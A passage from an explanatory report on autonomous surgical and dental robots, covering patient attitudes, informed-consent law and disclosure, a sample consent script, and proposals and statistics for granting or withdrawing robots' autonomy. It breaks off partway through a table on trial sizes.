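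The misconception also makes surveys harder to interpret. If someone imagines that a da Vinci operates alone, their answer about "robotic surgery" is an answer about autonomous surgery. Someone who knows that the surgeon controls the da Vinci may assume the same of a milling robot. Brar and colleagues want to reassure the public by explaining that surgeons control the robots. That explanation is good for teleoperated robots, but it would mislead a patient about to have a robot mill their knee.

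### Would patients choose the robot?

People who say they would accept a robot may not care much whether they get one. The spine patients chose between otherwise identical operations by surgeons they trusted, one with a robot and one without. Most (73%) had no preference, 16% wanted the robot and 11% did not. Only 6 of the 94 who answered yes or no said they had actively looked for a surgeon who used a robot. If a survey shows that patients accept robots, a hospital should not conclude that they are asking for them.

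Patients may also agree in practice to something they would hesitate over in a questionnaire. For example, thousands of people in Germany had ROBODOC operations, but we can't tell how many would have agreed if they had known that a new method might have unknown risks.

Hospitals that already use autonomous robots could learn more by offering eligible patients a real choice between the robot and surgery by hand. They would need to record who refuses the robot and why, and what each patient believed it would do.

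## What must a patient be told, and when is consent valid?

An operation by a robot needs the same consent as any other, but the patient must also be told that a machine will do part of the work while the clinician watches. Few laws mention this duty directly. In most places, it comes from general rules about disclosing risks and alternatives.

### The elements of consent

Consent is valid if the patient is able to make the decision (capacity), receives the relevant information (disclosure), understands it and chooses freely.

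A healthy adult's capacity to consent to a dental implant is rarely in doubt, but a sedative can remove that capacity for a few hours. The consent conversation therefore has to take place before any sedation.

Making sure a patient understands a procedure is harder than disclosing the facts about it. *Reimagining Informed Consent* (Koch, 2024) argues that half a century of legal duties to disclose have not achieved their ethical aims. One remedy is teach-back, in which patients explain the plan in their own words. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which all three teach-back interventions improved comprehension. For robotic surgery, *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* suggests asking patients to describe who chooses the path of a screw, how the system guides it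 and how the surgeon checks it.

Pressure on a patient's choice can be indirect. If a clinic has bought a robot and no longer employs anyone who operates by hand, its patients have little choice even though nobody is forcing them.

### Two standards for disclosure

Under the reasonable-doctor standard, which roughly half of US states use, doctors must disclose what a competent colleague would. This standard works poorly for a new robot because the few surgeons who use it determine what is normally disclosed, and they are probably the ones who like it most.

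Under the other standard, doctors must disclose whatever is material to the patient's decision. Two American judgments of 1972, *Canterbury v. Spence* and *Cobbs v. Grant*, introduced this standard and defined material information as what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider important. In *Canterbury*, a surgeon had not told a 19-year-old patient that a back operation carried a risk of paralysis, which the surgeon put at about 1%.

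UK law also takes account of the individual patient. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not mentioned a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician expected most such women to ask for a caesarean if they knew. Counsel's *Robotics the future of surgery* applies the judgment to robots, which means surgeons must make sure patients know the risks material to them in particular and the other reasonable treatments. A trumpeter, for example, would care more than most people about a small risk of a numb lip after a dental implant.

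In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors, rather than patients, decide which alternative treatments are reasonable. A doctor may leave an option out of the discussion if they consider it unreasonable and a responsible body of colleagues would agree.

### Does it matter in itself that a robot does the cutting?

A robot's autonomy is material if it changes the risk. But if trials showed that a robot and a surgeon cut equally safely, would the patient still need to know which one would operate?

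The best argument for telling the patient is that consent covers who acts on the body as well as the risk of harm. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a patient who had agreed to one surgeon had a claim for battery if another operated, even if the substitute made no mistake. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) lists such "ghost surgery" among three areas of law that may help with medical AI, along with cases on doctors' experience and on their financial conflicts of interest. Patients in the Vanderbilt interviews compared a robot to a trainee whose part in the operation a surgeon should disclose. Many patients also say they would think differently about care guided by AI, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025). A fact that would affect a reasonable patient's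 decision is material even if it doesn't change the risk of harm.

The best argument against disclosure is that a robot is a tool, and doctors do not ask permission to use their tools. In a focus group described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, one expert asked whether surgeons would need permission for each type of suture. A patient interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared the doctor to a plumber, whose customers don't ask about the tools. Operating theatres use many small automatic functions, and listing them all would make it harder for patients to notice the facts that matter. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports the view of Mello and colleagues that disclosing every AI tool could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. The word "autonomous"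 might also scare some patients away from the safer operation.

The comparison with tools is persuasive for a camera that follows an instrument, but much less so for a robot that mills a knee. Patients who choose a surgeon for their skill will assume that the surgeon does the cutting by hand, and correcting this takes one sentence. The risks are never quite the same either, even if a robot and a surgeon injure equally many patients, because only the robot can cut precisely in the wrong place after a bad registration.

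Koliou and colleagues warn against treating every hidden piece of software as a separate matter for consent, but also against treating uncertain systems as ordinary software. A workable rule would be to tell patients whenever a machine takes over an irreversible act they would expect the clinician to perform. The clinician need not mention the level of autonomy itself. In the Vanderbilt study, 98% of patients wanted to know how the robot would be used and 74% its level of autonomy, and a plain description of what the robot will do answers both questions.

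### The law in 2026

Cohen concluded that US doctors are generally not liable for failing to mention that AI helped them reach a recommendation. There may be exceptions if the patient asks, or if the system is especially opaque, plays an outsized role in the decision or is meant to cut costs. Five years later, in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke still found little case law and no duty to disclose in most cases. But both were discussing software that advises doctors, whereas a robot that cuts is part of the operation, which doctors already have to describe.

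**Texas** has the state rule most likely to apply to a surgical robot. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, providers who use AI in relation to a treatment must give the patient a notice by the day the treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page. Patients cannot sue under the rule. The state's attorney general enforces it, but must first give the provider 60 days to correct the violation.

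It is less clear which treatments need the notice. The law borrows its wording from a rule that requires disclosure to people "interacting with" government AI systems. Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying when a patient interacts with AI, while *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT, describes it as applying when AI is used in treatment. The difference matters in surgery, because an anaesthetised patient does not interact with the AI. A robot that only follows a fixed path may not count as AI. A clinic could also comply by disclosing that it uses AI without telling the patient whether a surgeon or a robot will do the cutting.

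A Texas law, SB 1188, also requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. It might cover software that interprets a planning scan.

Most other state laws passed in 2026 have little to do with surgery. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts 29 new laws in 20 states. Colorado's rewritten AI law exempts FDA-regulated medical devices and most activities of providers covered by federal health-privacy law. New consent rules in Colorado, Maine and Rhode Island cover psychotherapy and mental health care. Louisiana and Rhode Island require notice when AI records or documents a visit. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that Arizona will require consent for AI in behavioural health from January 2027.

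**In the European Union**, the AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. This rule fits chatbots better than surgical robots. A 2025 Italian law goes further and gives patients the right to know whenever AI is used in their care. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* considers that law alongside Italy's 2017 consent law and concludes that patients should get a meaningful explanation rather than a generic notice about technology.

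In the ROBODOC case, Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled on a robot that cut by itself. It held that the choice of method is primarily the doctor's, but if two methods are equally sound and differ in their risks or chances of success, the doctor must tell the patient about both. The clinic therefore had to explain manual surgery as well as the robot, though only in broad terms.

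Professional bodies tend to ask doctors to tell patients more than the statutes require. The American Medical Association's ethics code tells doctors who offer an innovative treatment to explain how it differs from the standard one, how much experience they and the profession have with it, and any conflicts of interest. The UK's General Medical Council tells doctors to discuss uncertainty and the option of doing nothing. Following this advice would give patients most of the information they need about an operation by a robot.

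### When the evidence is limited

The Bundesgerichtshof explained that doctors using a new method must make it unmistakably clear to patients that unknown complications are possible. They need not say this about a standard treatment, because it would only confuse and worry patients. Doctors must also pass on serious scientific warnings about specific dangers. They can leave out mere conjecture, but with a new method they may have to disclose a suspicion once it is strong enough. By this test, doctors who offered ROBODOC to hip patients after 2003 should presumably have told them about the dislocations in Honl's trial.

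A change in a device's material does not necessarily make a method new, according to *Haftung bei Neulandmethode*. Having a robot start to make the cut itself is a much bigger change than using a new material.

If a new robot has injured nobody so far, the clinician should also say how few patients it has treated. Clinicians should say exactly how many times they have done the procedure with a robot, because "a few" could mean three or thirty. *Liability in robotic gyn surgery* (2023) discusses a surgeon who told a patient "I have done a few" robotic hysterectomies before an operation that led to complications.

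Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, discuss an imaginary patient who worries that a machine will perform parts of her operation. They want the surgeon to explain when the automated parts occur, what the surgeon will be doing then, and what nobody yet knows. They add that true informed consent might be impossible for an unproven procedure. That claim is too strong, since patients can understand that evidence is thin. It is harder to say whether their consent makes it acceptable to perform the procedure.

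### Can disclosure make up for poor evidence?

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, argue that it cannot. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Consent can make an act acceptable that would otherwise be wrong, such as cutting into someone.
2. It can do this because it lets patients choose according to their own values.
3. Whether a tool is safe, effective and fair does not depend on a patient's values, and patients are in no position to check or correct it.
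4. A warning and a signature therefore cannot make it acceptable to use a tool without adequate evidence.

A hospital should establish that a tool is good enough before asking which choices belong to the patient. Patients can decide whether to use a mental health chatbot, for example, but they usually cannot opt out of an automatic sepsis alert, just as they do not choose how the hospital keeps its operating rooms sterile.

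Cohen observed that the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when a doctor lacks good reason to believe an AI's recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that a reasonable patient would want to know this. But they argue that if the doctor has credible reason to think the AI is faulty, asking for consent does not make using it ethical.

The argument also applies to poor supervision. A dentist could truthfully warn a patient that a drill might reach the nerve before anyone could stop it. In the earlier example, slowing the drill for the last 2 mm would have added only 6 seconds. The warning would not excuse a manufacturer who left out that slowdown, because the patient gains nothing they value from faster drilling.

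The Bundesgerichtshof reasoned in the same order, asking first whether the doctors had responsibly weighed the new method against the old one, and then what they had told the woman. However, the outcome also shows that disclosure can legally absolve doctors to some extent. She lost because they had warned her about nerve damage, although they gave that warning when explaining the conventional operation.

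Trials of new devices are compatible with the argument that consent cannot make up for missing evidence, although they may seem to contradict it. Every device has its first patients, and nobody can have strong clinical evidence before treating them, so trials ask volunteers to accept this uncertainty. But consent is only one of several conditions, since an ethics committee must first judge the risks reasonable, and researchers monitor the results and can stop the trial early.

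They do show that it needs a standard for how much evidence is enough, which Spector-Bagdady and London do not supply. How much is enough also depends partly on patients' values. Someone with a fatal illness and no other options might reasonably accept much weaker evidence than someone having a tooth replaced. This weakens the third step, but it hardly helps the makers of hip, knee and dental robots, whose patients have a good alternative in surgery by hand.

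### Software updates after the patient agrees

A manufacturer may update a robot after a patient has signed the consent form but before the operation. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* recommends a new discussion, and new consent where appropriate, if an update materially changes the risk or what the software can do. A clearer menu would not require a new discussion. But if the robot now drills faster or can revise its own plan, the patient has not agreed to the operation as it will be performed. A simple test is whether the clinician would now say anything different in the consent conversation.

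An FDA-approved change plan allows the company to make the update, but it does not extend the patient's consent to the new version. Hospitals could keep the old version for patients who have already consented, unless the update fixes a safety fault. In that case, the surgeon should explain the change before any sedation and offer to postpone the procedure. The same paediatric paper recommends recording the software version in the patient's notes; otherwise, nobody could tell whether it had changed.

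### Refusing the robot but not the surgery

Chappell and Teven think a surgeon should perform the standard operation if the patient understands the likely results and still prefers it, even if the evidence favours the robot. A surgeon who is uncomfortable doing so should refer the patient to a colleague. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds that patients who refuse AI should not face unjustified delay or worse care where a reasonable alternative exists.

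Patients can refuse any treatment, but they cannot make a surgeon perform one that the surgeon considers unsafe. Some procedures also have no manual version. A patient who refuses laser eye surgery, for example, has to choose glasses, contact lenses or a different kind of operation. For knees and dental implants, surgery by hand is standard, so a clinic that offers only robotic surgery should tell patients this before their planning scan.

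### Changes of plan under anaesthetic

The most likely change of plan is that the robot stops and the surgeon finishes by hand, as happened in 10% of the Singapore knee operations. Since surgeons can foresee this, they should ask the patient to agree to it beforehand. The General Medical Council likewise advises doctors to discuss in advance any problems they may find while the patient cannot make a decision.

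In an emergency, doctors can sometimes treat a patient without consent. Koliou and colleagues cite UK guidance that lets doctors give immediately necessary treatment to a patient who lacks capacity if they cannot establish the patient's wishes. This would cover stopping an unexpected bleed, but not a change made for convenience. If a patient has refused the robot, the team knows their wishes and cannot switch to it just to save time when the operation is running late.

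If a robot can revise its plan during an operation, the patient should agree to limits in advance, such as which tissue the robot may remove and which changes need the surgeon's approval. Consent to small adjustments to the angle of a knee implant does not cover a different implant. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes that a person should consent afresh before any robot does something irreversible, such as making a surgical incision, but an unconscious patient cannot do this.

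### Stopping mid-drill

A dental patient under local anaesthetic can withdraw consent while the robot is drilling. In *Mims v. Boland* (1964), a Georgia court set two conditions for withdrawing consent during a procedure: the patient must make the withdrawal unmistakable, and stopping must be medically feasible. The first condition is hard to meet for a patient who cannot speak during drilling. The dentist should agree on a hand signal with the patient beforehand, stop whenever the patient gives it, and only then ask whether it meant pain, panic or a change of mind.

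The drilling can almost always be stopped, but the patient may not be able to leave straight away. The dentist still has to take the drill out, control any bleeding and close the gum.

A dentist holding a drill can feel the patient flinch, but a dentist using a robot has to see the patient's signal and press a pedal, which might take more than a second. A stop button in the patient's hand would avoid that delay. The manufacturer would have to ensure that an accidental press did no harm and that the arm did not lock with the drill inside a moving jaw.

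### Recordings of the operation

Companies want recordings of operations to train their software. Koliou and colleagues treat the lawful use of a patient's data as a separate question from consent to treatment, so a clinic should ask separately for permission to use the recording. A patient who refuses that permission should still get the operation.

In the United States, a company can own patient data once the hospital has removed identifying details, according to Chappell and Teven. EU law requires a legal basis for using identifiable health data, which need not be consent. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* recommends letting families change their permissions over time and giving them a clear way to withdraw. After a withdrawal, a hospital can delete a recording, but a company cannot easily remove what a model has already learned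 from it. The clinic should explain this before the patient decides.

The clinic should also disclose any payment for the recordings. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose research or financial interests that may affect their medical judgment. Only 22% of the Vanderbilt patients wanted to know about payments between the surgeon or hospital and the robot's maker, but a conflict of interest can affect a trusted surgeon's advice.

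### What to tell a patient before an implant operation

Suppose a patient is missing a lower back tooth and the clinic has a Level 2 robot like Remebot, which drills the hole and inserts the implant by itself. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* suggests opening with a sentence saying that an AI system "will assist your clinician" and that a human remains responsible. That is reasonable for diagnostic software, but here "assist" would hide the most important fact, that the robot does the drilling and insertion itself. The draft below is more direct. The dentist's own figures in it are invented.

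| What the dentist says | Why |
|---|---|
| "A robot will drill the hole in your jaw and screw in the implant. I plan the position, bring the drill to the right place and watch. I won't be holding the drill while it cuts." | The patient would otherwise expect the dentist to do the drilling. |
| "Any implant can fail or get infected. The drill can also damage the nerve to your lower lip and chin, and the numbness can be permanent. Would that affect your work or anything you love doing?" | These are the main risks with or without a robot. The question finds out whether one of them matters especially to this patient. |
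| "The robot finds its way using a marker glued to your teeth. If the marker slips, the robot could drill in the wrong place. I'll keep checking it, and I can stop the robot, but not instantly." | The robot adds this risk, and patients should not think that supervision removes it. |
| "Robots usually place implants closer to the plan than dentists do freehand. Nobody has shown that those implants last longer. The method is quite new, so it may have risks we don't know about." | Patients could mistake accuracy for a health benefit. German law requires the warning about unknown risks for a new method. |
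| "I've placed 400 implants by hand and 30 with this robot. Twice it stopped and I finished by hand. If that happens, may I do the same for you?" | Numbers are clearer than "a few". The dentist also gets permission for a foreseeable change of plan. |
| "You can have the implant without the robot. I can drill freehand or with a printed guide, which costs less. You could also have a bridge or a denture, or leave the gap. You won't wait longer if you say no to the robot." | A free choice requires reasonable alternatives and no penalty for refusing. |
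| "You'll be awake. If you raise your left hand, I'll stop the drill as fast as I can, and then we'll talk." | Patients need a way to withdraw consent when they cannot speak. |
| "If an update changes what the robot does or how risky it is, I'll tell you before the operation and you can think again." | The patient is agreeing to the robot as it works today. |
| "The manufacturer would like a recording to train its software. It doesn't pay us for these. You can refuse and still have the operation." | Treatment and data use are separate decisions. |
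| "Can you tell me in your own words what the robot will do and what I'll do?" | The answer shows whether the patient has understood. |

This takes about three minutes to read aloud, not counting the patient's answers and questions. It leaves out the level of autonomy, how the cameras work and the average error in millimetres, which few patients could use to decide. A dentist should have those details ready for anyone who asks.

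A patient under general anaesthetic cannot give a hand signal while a robot mills their knee. Before the operation, the surgeon would have to ask which changes of plan the patient would accept, and name the person who would finish the operation if the robot could not.

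## What should a robot have to show before it is allowed to do more?

Patients can refuse a robot, but because they cannot test it themselves, someone else has to decide which parts of an operation it may carry out by itself and when to withdraw that permission. Most proposals would widen a robot's autonomy in steps. They differ on who should decide each step, and hardly any specify how many successful operations a robot would need.

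### Treating the robot as a trainee

Hospitals already give surgeons more responsibility in stages. A trainee starts with the simpler parts of an operation and takes on others as the supervising surgeon gains confidence. Qualified surgeons go through a similar process when they learn to use a teleoperated robot. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* describes a 2024 European guideline for bowel surgeons that requires simulation, exercises on models and tissue, supervised operations and a formal assessment. A society of urologists recommends at least three to five supervised operations before a surgeon works independently, then 20 to 24 operations a year to keep that permission. In *Procedural robotic surgery training*, a 2025 consensus study, UK trainees agreed that assessors should also consider errors, audit the surgeon's cases and repeat the assessment every five years.

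Navab and Jiang want robots to follow a similar path, first learning from a surgeon's demonstrations and corrections, then working as an assistant, and eventually guiding the surgeon in some routine tasks. In the medical journal JAMA, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in 2026 that autonomous clinical AI should need a licence. As Gumbs and colleagues summarise it, regulators would keep reassessing the system instead of approving it once as a device. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI also borrows from how the medical profession examines doctors.

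The comparison with trainees helps to set the order of the steps, but it is a poor guide to how many cases a robot should complete. Five supervised operations can be enough for a surgeon because the surgeon already has a medical degree and years of practice, and can explain what they would do if something unusual happened. A robot lacks that background, and might complete five operations perfectly and then cut the wrong vessel in a sixth patient whose anatomy was missing from its training data.

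Unlike trainees, robots with the same hardware and software should behave alike, so developers can pool results from many hospitals. But these robots also share faults, and an update can introduce a new fault in all of them at once. Reassessment every five years would be far too slow for a robot whose software changes several times a year.

### What surgeons' groups propose

Lee and colleagues propose tying clinical evidence and rules for surgeons to each level of autonomy. At Levels 2 and 3, the main safeguard is that a surgeon reviews what the robot is about to do. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough at higher levels. They do not propose how much evidence to require or how to move a robot back to a lower level.

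The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), which represents keyhole surgeons, published two relevant white papers in June 2026. One, by Guzman and colleagues, would require robots in its highest risk tier to go through trials in several phases and show that they are at least as good as standard care. Manufacturers would then report on performance every month, take part in a registry and build in "automatic shutdown triggers". The white paper leaves important numbers blank, giving the minimum number of procedures as "X" and the deadline for reporting a critical incident as "X hours".

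Guzman and colleagues base the order of the studies on IDEAL, an existing framework for evaluating new operations. For a robot that uses AI, researchers would start with the software alone and with simulators, then treat the first few patients. Larger studies at several hospitals would follow, to settle which patients and outcomes a trial should cover. Researchers would run a randomised comparison only after those studies, and would continue monitoring the robot after it came into wide use.

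The other SAGES paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, would give hospitals much of the work. A committee of clinicians, patients and AI specialists would review each system, and the hospital could withdraw it based on regular audits. Surgeons might need a separate certificate for each AI tool. A large teaching hospital could probably manage this, but the paper acknowledges that many hospitals lack the money and expertise, and suggests that these hospitals work with medical societies and insurers.

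Gumbs and colleagues, writing for a French surgical initiative, oppose a ban on autonomy because surgeons already use lasers and milling robots. They want each device's level of autonomy declared, evaluated and open to revision, with automatic suspension if the device's performance falls below a threshold. They also propose evaluation in accredited centres and a national early-access scheme, under which hospitals would be paid provisionally for using a new device while a registry followed it for three years.

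### The ARC proposal

The most detailed rules for granting and withdrawing permission come from Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), published in September. Both work for Wybe Labs, which develops tools for governing robots, so they have a commercial interest in such rules.

ARC separates a robot's abilities from its permissions. Developers or a testing consortium first check how the robot's AI model responds to physical danger. An independent body then tests the complete robot. Finally, the site's operator and a named responsible person permit one robot to do one type of task at that site, so the same robot could be allowed to do more in a warehouse than in a care home.

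The scheme's permission levels range from A0, where a person controls the robot remotely, to A5, full autonomy, which no robot can yet earn. Closer contact with people lowers the limit. A robot that physically helps someone may reach A2, supervised task autonomy, if a person is watching. For clinical acts on the body, the limit is A1, assisted execution, so the act remains the health professional's and the robot is at most their instrument.

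Eide and Holt's worked example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. To earn A3, it needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved injury or near miss. They acknowledge that nobody has validated these thresholds. 400 hours is also too short to check the intervention limit. The limit allows one intervention in that time, but a robot that needed help twice as often as permitted would still have about a 41% chance of meeting it. Even 400 hours without any intervention would be compatible with a true rate of 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit.

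Hours are also a poor unit for surgery, and counting operations would make more sense. A robot that cuts for ten minutes in each operation would need 2,400 operations at one hospital to reach 400 hours of cutting.

ARC's most specific rules are about withdrawing permission. If a robot stops meeting its conditions, its permission is automatically suspended and it drops one level. A minor injury or near miss also triggers suspension, and an injury that needs treatment ends the permission. Automatic rules are attractive because a hospital that has paid for an expensive robot has a reason to keep using it.

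But applying these rules literally to surgery would remove good robots along with bad ones, because some patients get infections that need treatment even when the operation goes well. Rules for surgery would have to compare injuries with the number expected from surgery by hand. Staff might also stop reporting near misses if every report shut down the robot. And a milling robot that a surgeon cannot guide by hand has no lower level of autonomy, so demoting it would mean going back to manual surgery.

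| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence needed to do more | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon-style credentialing | Hospital | Supervised cases, errors and an audit | Too few cases or a failed reassessment |
| Lee and colleagues | FDA for the robot, with medical societies | Clinical evidence suited to the level; no amounts given | No procedure given |
| Guzman and colleagues | FDA, with societies advising on what to measure | Trials in several phases; number left as "X" | Automatic shutdown triggers; no values given |
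| *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* | Hospital committee | Review of the system and training of its users | Withdrawal after an audit |
| Gumbs and colleagues | Accredited centres and national bodies | Validation for each procedure, then a registry | Automatic suspension; no values given |
| Eide and Holt | Site operator and a named person, after independent tests | Supervised hours, interventions and incidents | Automatic demotion, suspension or revocation |

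### What a short run of successes proves

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a robot succeeds in all of eight cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 31%, because a robot that failed that often would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the results, and the true rate may be much lower.

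| Test | Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| SRT-H on pig gallbladders | 8 | 31% |
| Polaris cataract robot, adverse events | 10 patients | 26% |
| Yakebot, if every implant counts separately | 36 implants | 8% |
| Yakebot, if only patients count | 6 patients | 39% |
| TSolution One knee trial, seven serious complications | 115 patients | 2.6% |
| Number needed for a bound below 1% | 299 | Just under 1% |
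| Number needed for a bound below 0.1% | 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

The two Yakebot rows are based on the same operations. Implants in one jaw share a registration, so the best figure is probably between 8% and 39%, depending on how often a failure would affect the whole jaw.

The calculation also covers only cases like those tested. SRT-H worked on dead organs that people had already dissected, so its result gives no bound for a bleeding patient. Later accounts can easily omit such limits. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026), a viewpoint in the magazine of the American College of Surgeons, states that AI-trained robots have performed gallbladder removals without direct human intervention. If this refers to SRT-H, the robot did only one stage of the operation.

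*CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a companion paper to ARC, applies the same kind of arithmetic to a robot that moves patients from a bed to a wheelchair. It would require the robot to pass on every critical ability, so precise positioning could not make up for failing to notice that a patient was falling. This is a good rule for surgery too, where accurate cutting should not make up for failing to notice a ligament in the way. But the test for falls has only 15 simulated events. Eide and Holt calculate that a robot with a perfect score could still miss about 19% of falls, so they want operators to keep collecting evidence after the robot enters use.

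If the robot fails once, a developer needs 473 cases instead of 299 to get the bound on the failure rate below 1%. A company might prefer to fix the fault and start counting again, which is reasonable if the fix works, but the earlier successes then belong to an older version. The same problem arises with every update that changes how the robot cuts. Developers can rerun simulator tests overnight, but not operations on patients.

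### Finding rare injuries after release

A severed nerve or a torn artery can matter a great deal even if it happens to only one patient in 1,000. To rule out a higher rate, researchers need almost 3,000 operations without a case, which is more than any trial of a self-acting robot described so far has included. Researchers can find such injuries only by following patients after the robot goes on sale.

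A registry is better for this purpose than the FDA's incident reports because it also counts uneventful operations. For a robot that acts on its own, each entry should include the software version, who or what was moving the instrument, any takeover, and how the patient was doing months later. Guzman and colleagues would make registration compulsory for high-risk devices. The other SAGES paper suggests using databases that medical societies already run, and the UK trainees agreed that a central registry should cover all robotic surgery.

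A registry also makes automatic suspension practical. Suppose surgeons expect a serious injury in 1% of operations, and a hospital doing 100 a year suspends its robot after the third injury in a year. If the robot is as safe as expected, the hospital has an 8% chance of suspending it needlessly that year. If the true rate has risen to 3%, the hospital has only a 58% chance of suspending it within the year.

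Ten such hospitals together do 1,000 operations. If they suspend the robot after 16 injuries, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%, and the chance of detecting a 3% injury rate is over 99%. Permission for one robot at one site, as in ARC, therefore requires data from many sites. The suspension should take effect from the next operation, because shutting the robot down halfway through a cut could injure the patient.

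Registries are worse at showing whether robots are safer than surgeons. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an injury rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 200, researchers would need about 4,700 operations by each method. Even then, surgeons may have chosen the robot for their easier patients. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* predicts that studies of existing records, with computer-generated comparison groups, will replace some randomised trials. Such studies could help researchers choose which questions to test, but they cannot correct for surgeons' unrecorded reasons for choosing one method over the other.

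### Would a fixed cap protect patients?

The case for a cap is that enthusiastic hospitals can adopt robots before there is good evidence for them. German hospitals used ROBODOC on thousands of patients before good trials had compared it with surgery by hand. A cap is also simple to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a surgeon is guiding the instrument much more easily than whether a robot's failure rate is below 1%.

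ARC's particular cap has weak support, however. Eide and Holt base it on a study of older people's perceptions of social robots, which is relevant to care at home but provides no evidence about injuries from milling bone or drilling a jaw. Taken literally, the A1 limit would also rule out robots already in use. The TSolution One, AquaBeam, ARTAS, Remebot and Yakebot all carry out a task while a clinician watches, which ARC classes as A2. Eide and Holt probably had care robots in mind, but their category covers all clinical acts on the body.

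A permanent cap on robots' autonomy would do the most harm if robots became safer than surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery*, a 2026 review, raises the possibility that AI will become the standard treatment and no longer need human supervision. Adding a surgeon may not always make a good robot safer. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites evidence that people and AI working together do worse on average than whichever of the two is better alone, especially when making decisions. That evidence is not specific to surgery, and today's robots still need someone to finish the operations they cannot complete.

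An objection in the 2026 review is that a court cannot punish a robot, so people must answer for what it does. This is a reason to name a responsible manufacturer and hospital, but it does not require a surgeon to guide the instrument if patients do better when the robot guides it.

Some advocates of autonomy argue that it could help patients who have no surgeon. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* puts the worldwide shortfall at about 143 million operations a year. Navab and Jiang hope that a robot trained at a central hospital could bring expert care to rural clinics. *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) reports on a meeting in Indianapolis that also considered disaster zones and battlefields. Its participants expected autonomy to grow gradually, with people remaining central. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health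 research, has a programme to develop autonomous surgical robots faster.

Where there is no surgeon, a robot should be compared with no treatment instead. Suppose 20 in 100 patients with a condition would die untreated, 5 would die if a robot operated and 1 would die if a surgeon did. The robot would be unacceptable in a city hospital, but it could save 15 in 100 patients at a remote clinic with no surgeon. Even without its cap, ARC would make this benefit hard to establish, because such a clinic cannot accumulate hours of surgical supervision.

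But no current robot could provide that care. A bone-milling robot needs a surgeon to open the knee, check the registration and take over if it stops. The patient also needs a scan, an anaesthetic and someone to treat complications. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* points out that the health systems with the greatest need are the least able to afford the technology, and warns of "ethics dumping", in which companies test products in poorer countries to avoid the stricter standards at home. For now, the shortage of surgeons is a good reason to fund research on autonomous robots, but not to relax the rules for those already on sale.

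A cap on a robot's autonomy is easiest to defend if it can be changed one task at a time as evidence comes in. A surgeon would directly control any irreversible act until a trial supported letting the robot do it alone. Robots that already cut bone or drill jaws could continue under supervision while registries collected the missing evidence, since the trials so far do not suggest that stopping them all would make patients safer.

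### A trial that could lift a cap

A trial could compare two modes of the same knee robot. In one, the surgeon guides the arm, and in the other, the robot makes the same cuts while the surgeon watches. Researchers would randomly assign patients to a mode and use the same scan, planning method and implant in both. Any difference in results would then come from whether the surgeon or the robot made the cuts. The waterjet trial left open whether this affects results.

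Before a robot treats patients, its developer should show that it stops safely when something goes wrong. Testers could use simulators and cadavers to introduce faults such as a slipped marker, a loose pin or a ligament in the cutter's path. For each kind of fault, 299 safe responses in a row would show with 95% confidence that the robot responds unsafely less than 1% of the time, provided the conditions varied enough that the tests were not just repeats. A small study in patients would follow, with a surgeon ready to take over and an independent committee able to stop the study.

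The size of the main trial depends on how much extra risk patients and surgeons would tolerate. If 2% of patients have a serious complication when the surgeon guides the arm, these are roughly the numbers needed for an 80% chance of a clear answer:

| What the trial has to show | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| Autonomous cutting adds no more than 2 percentage points | 770 |
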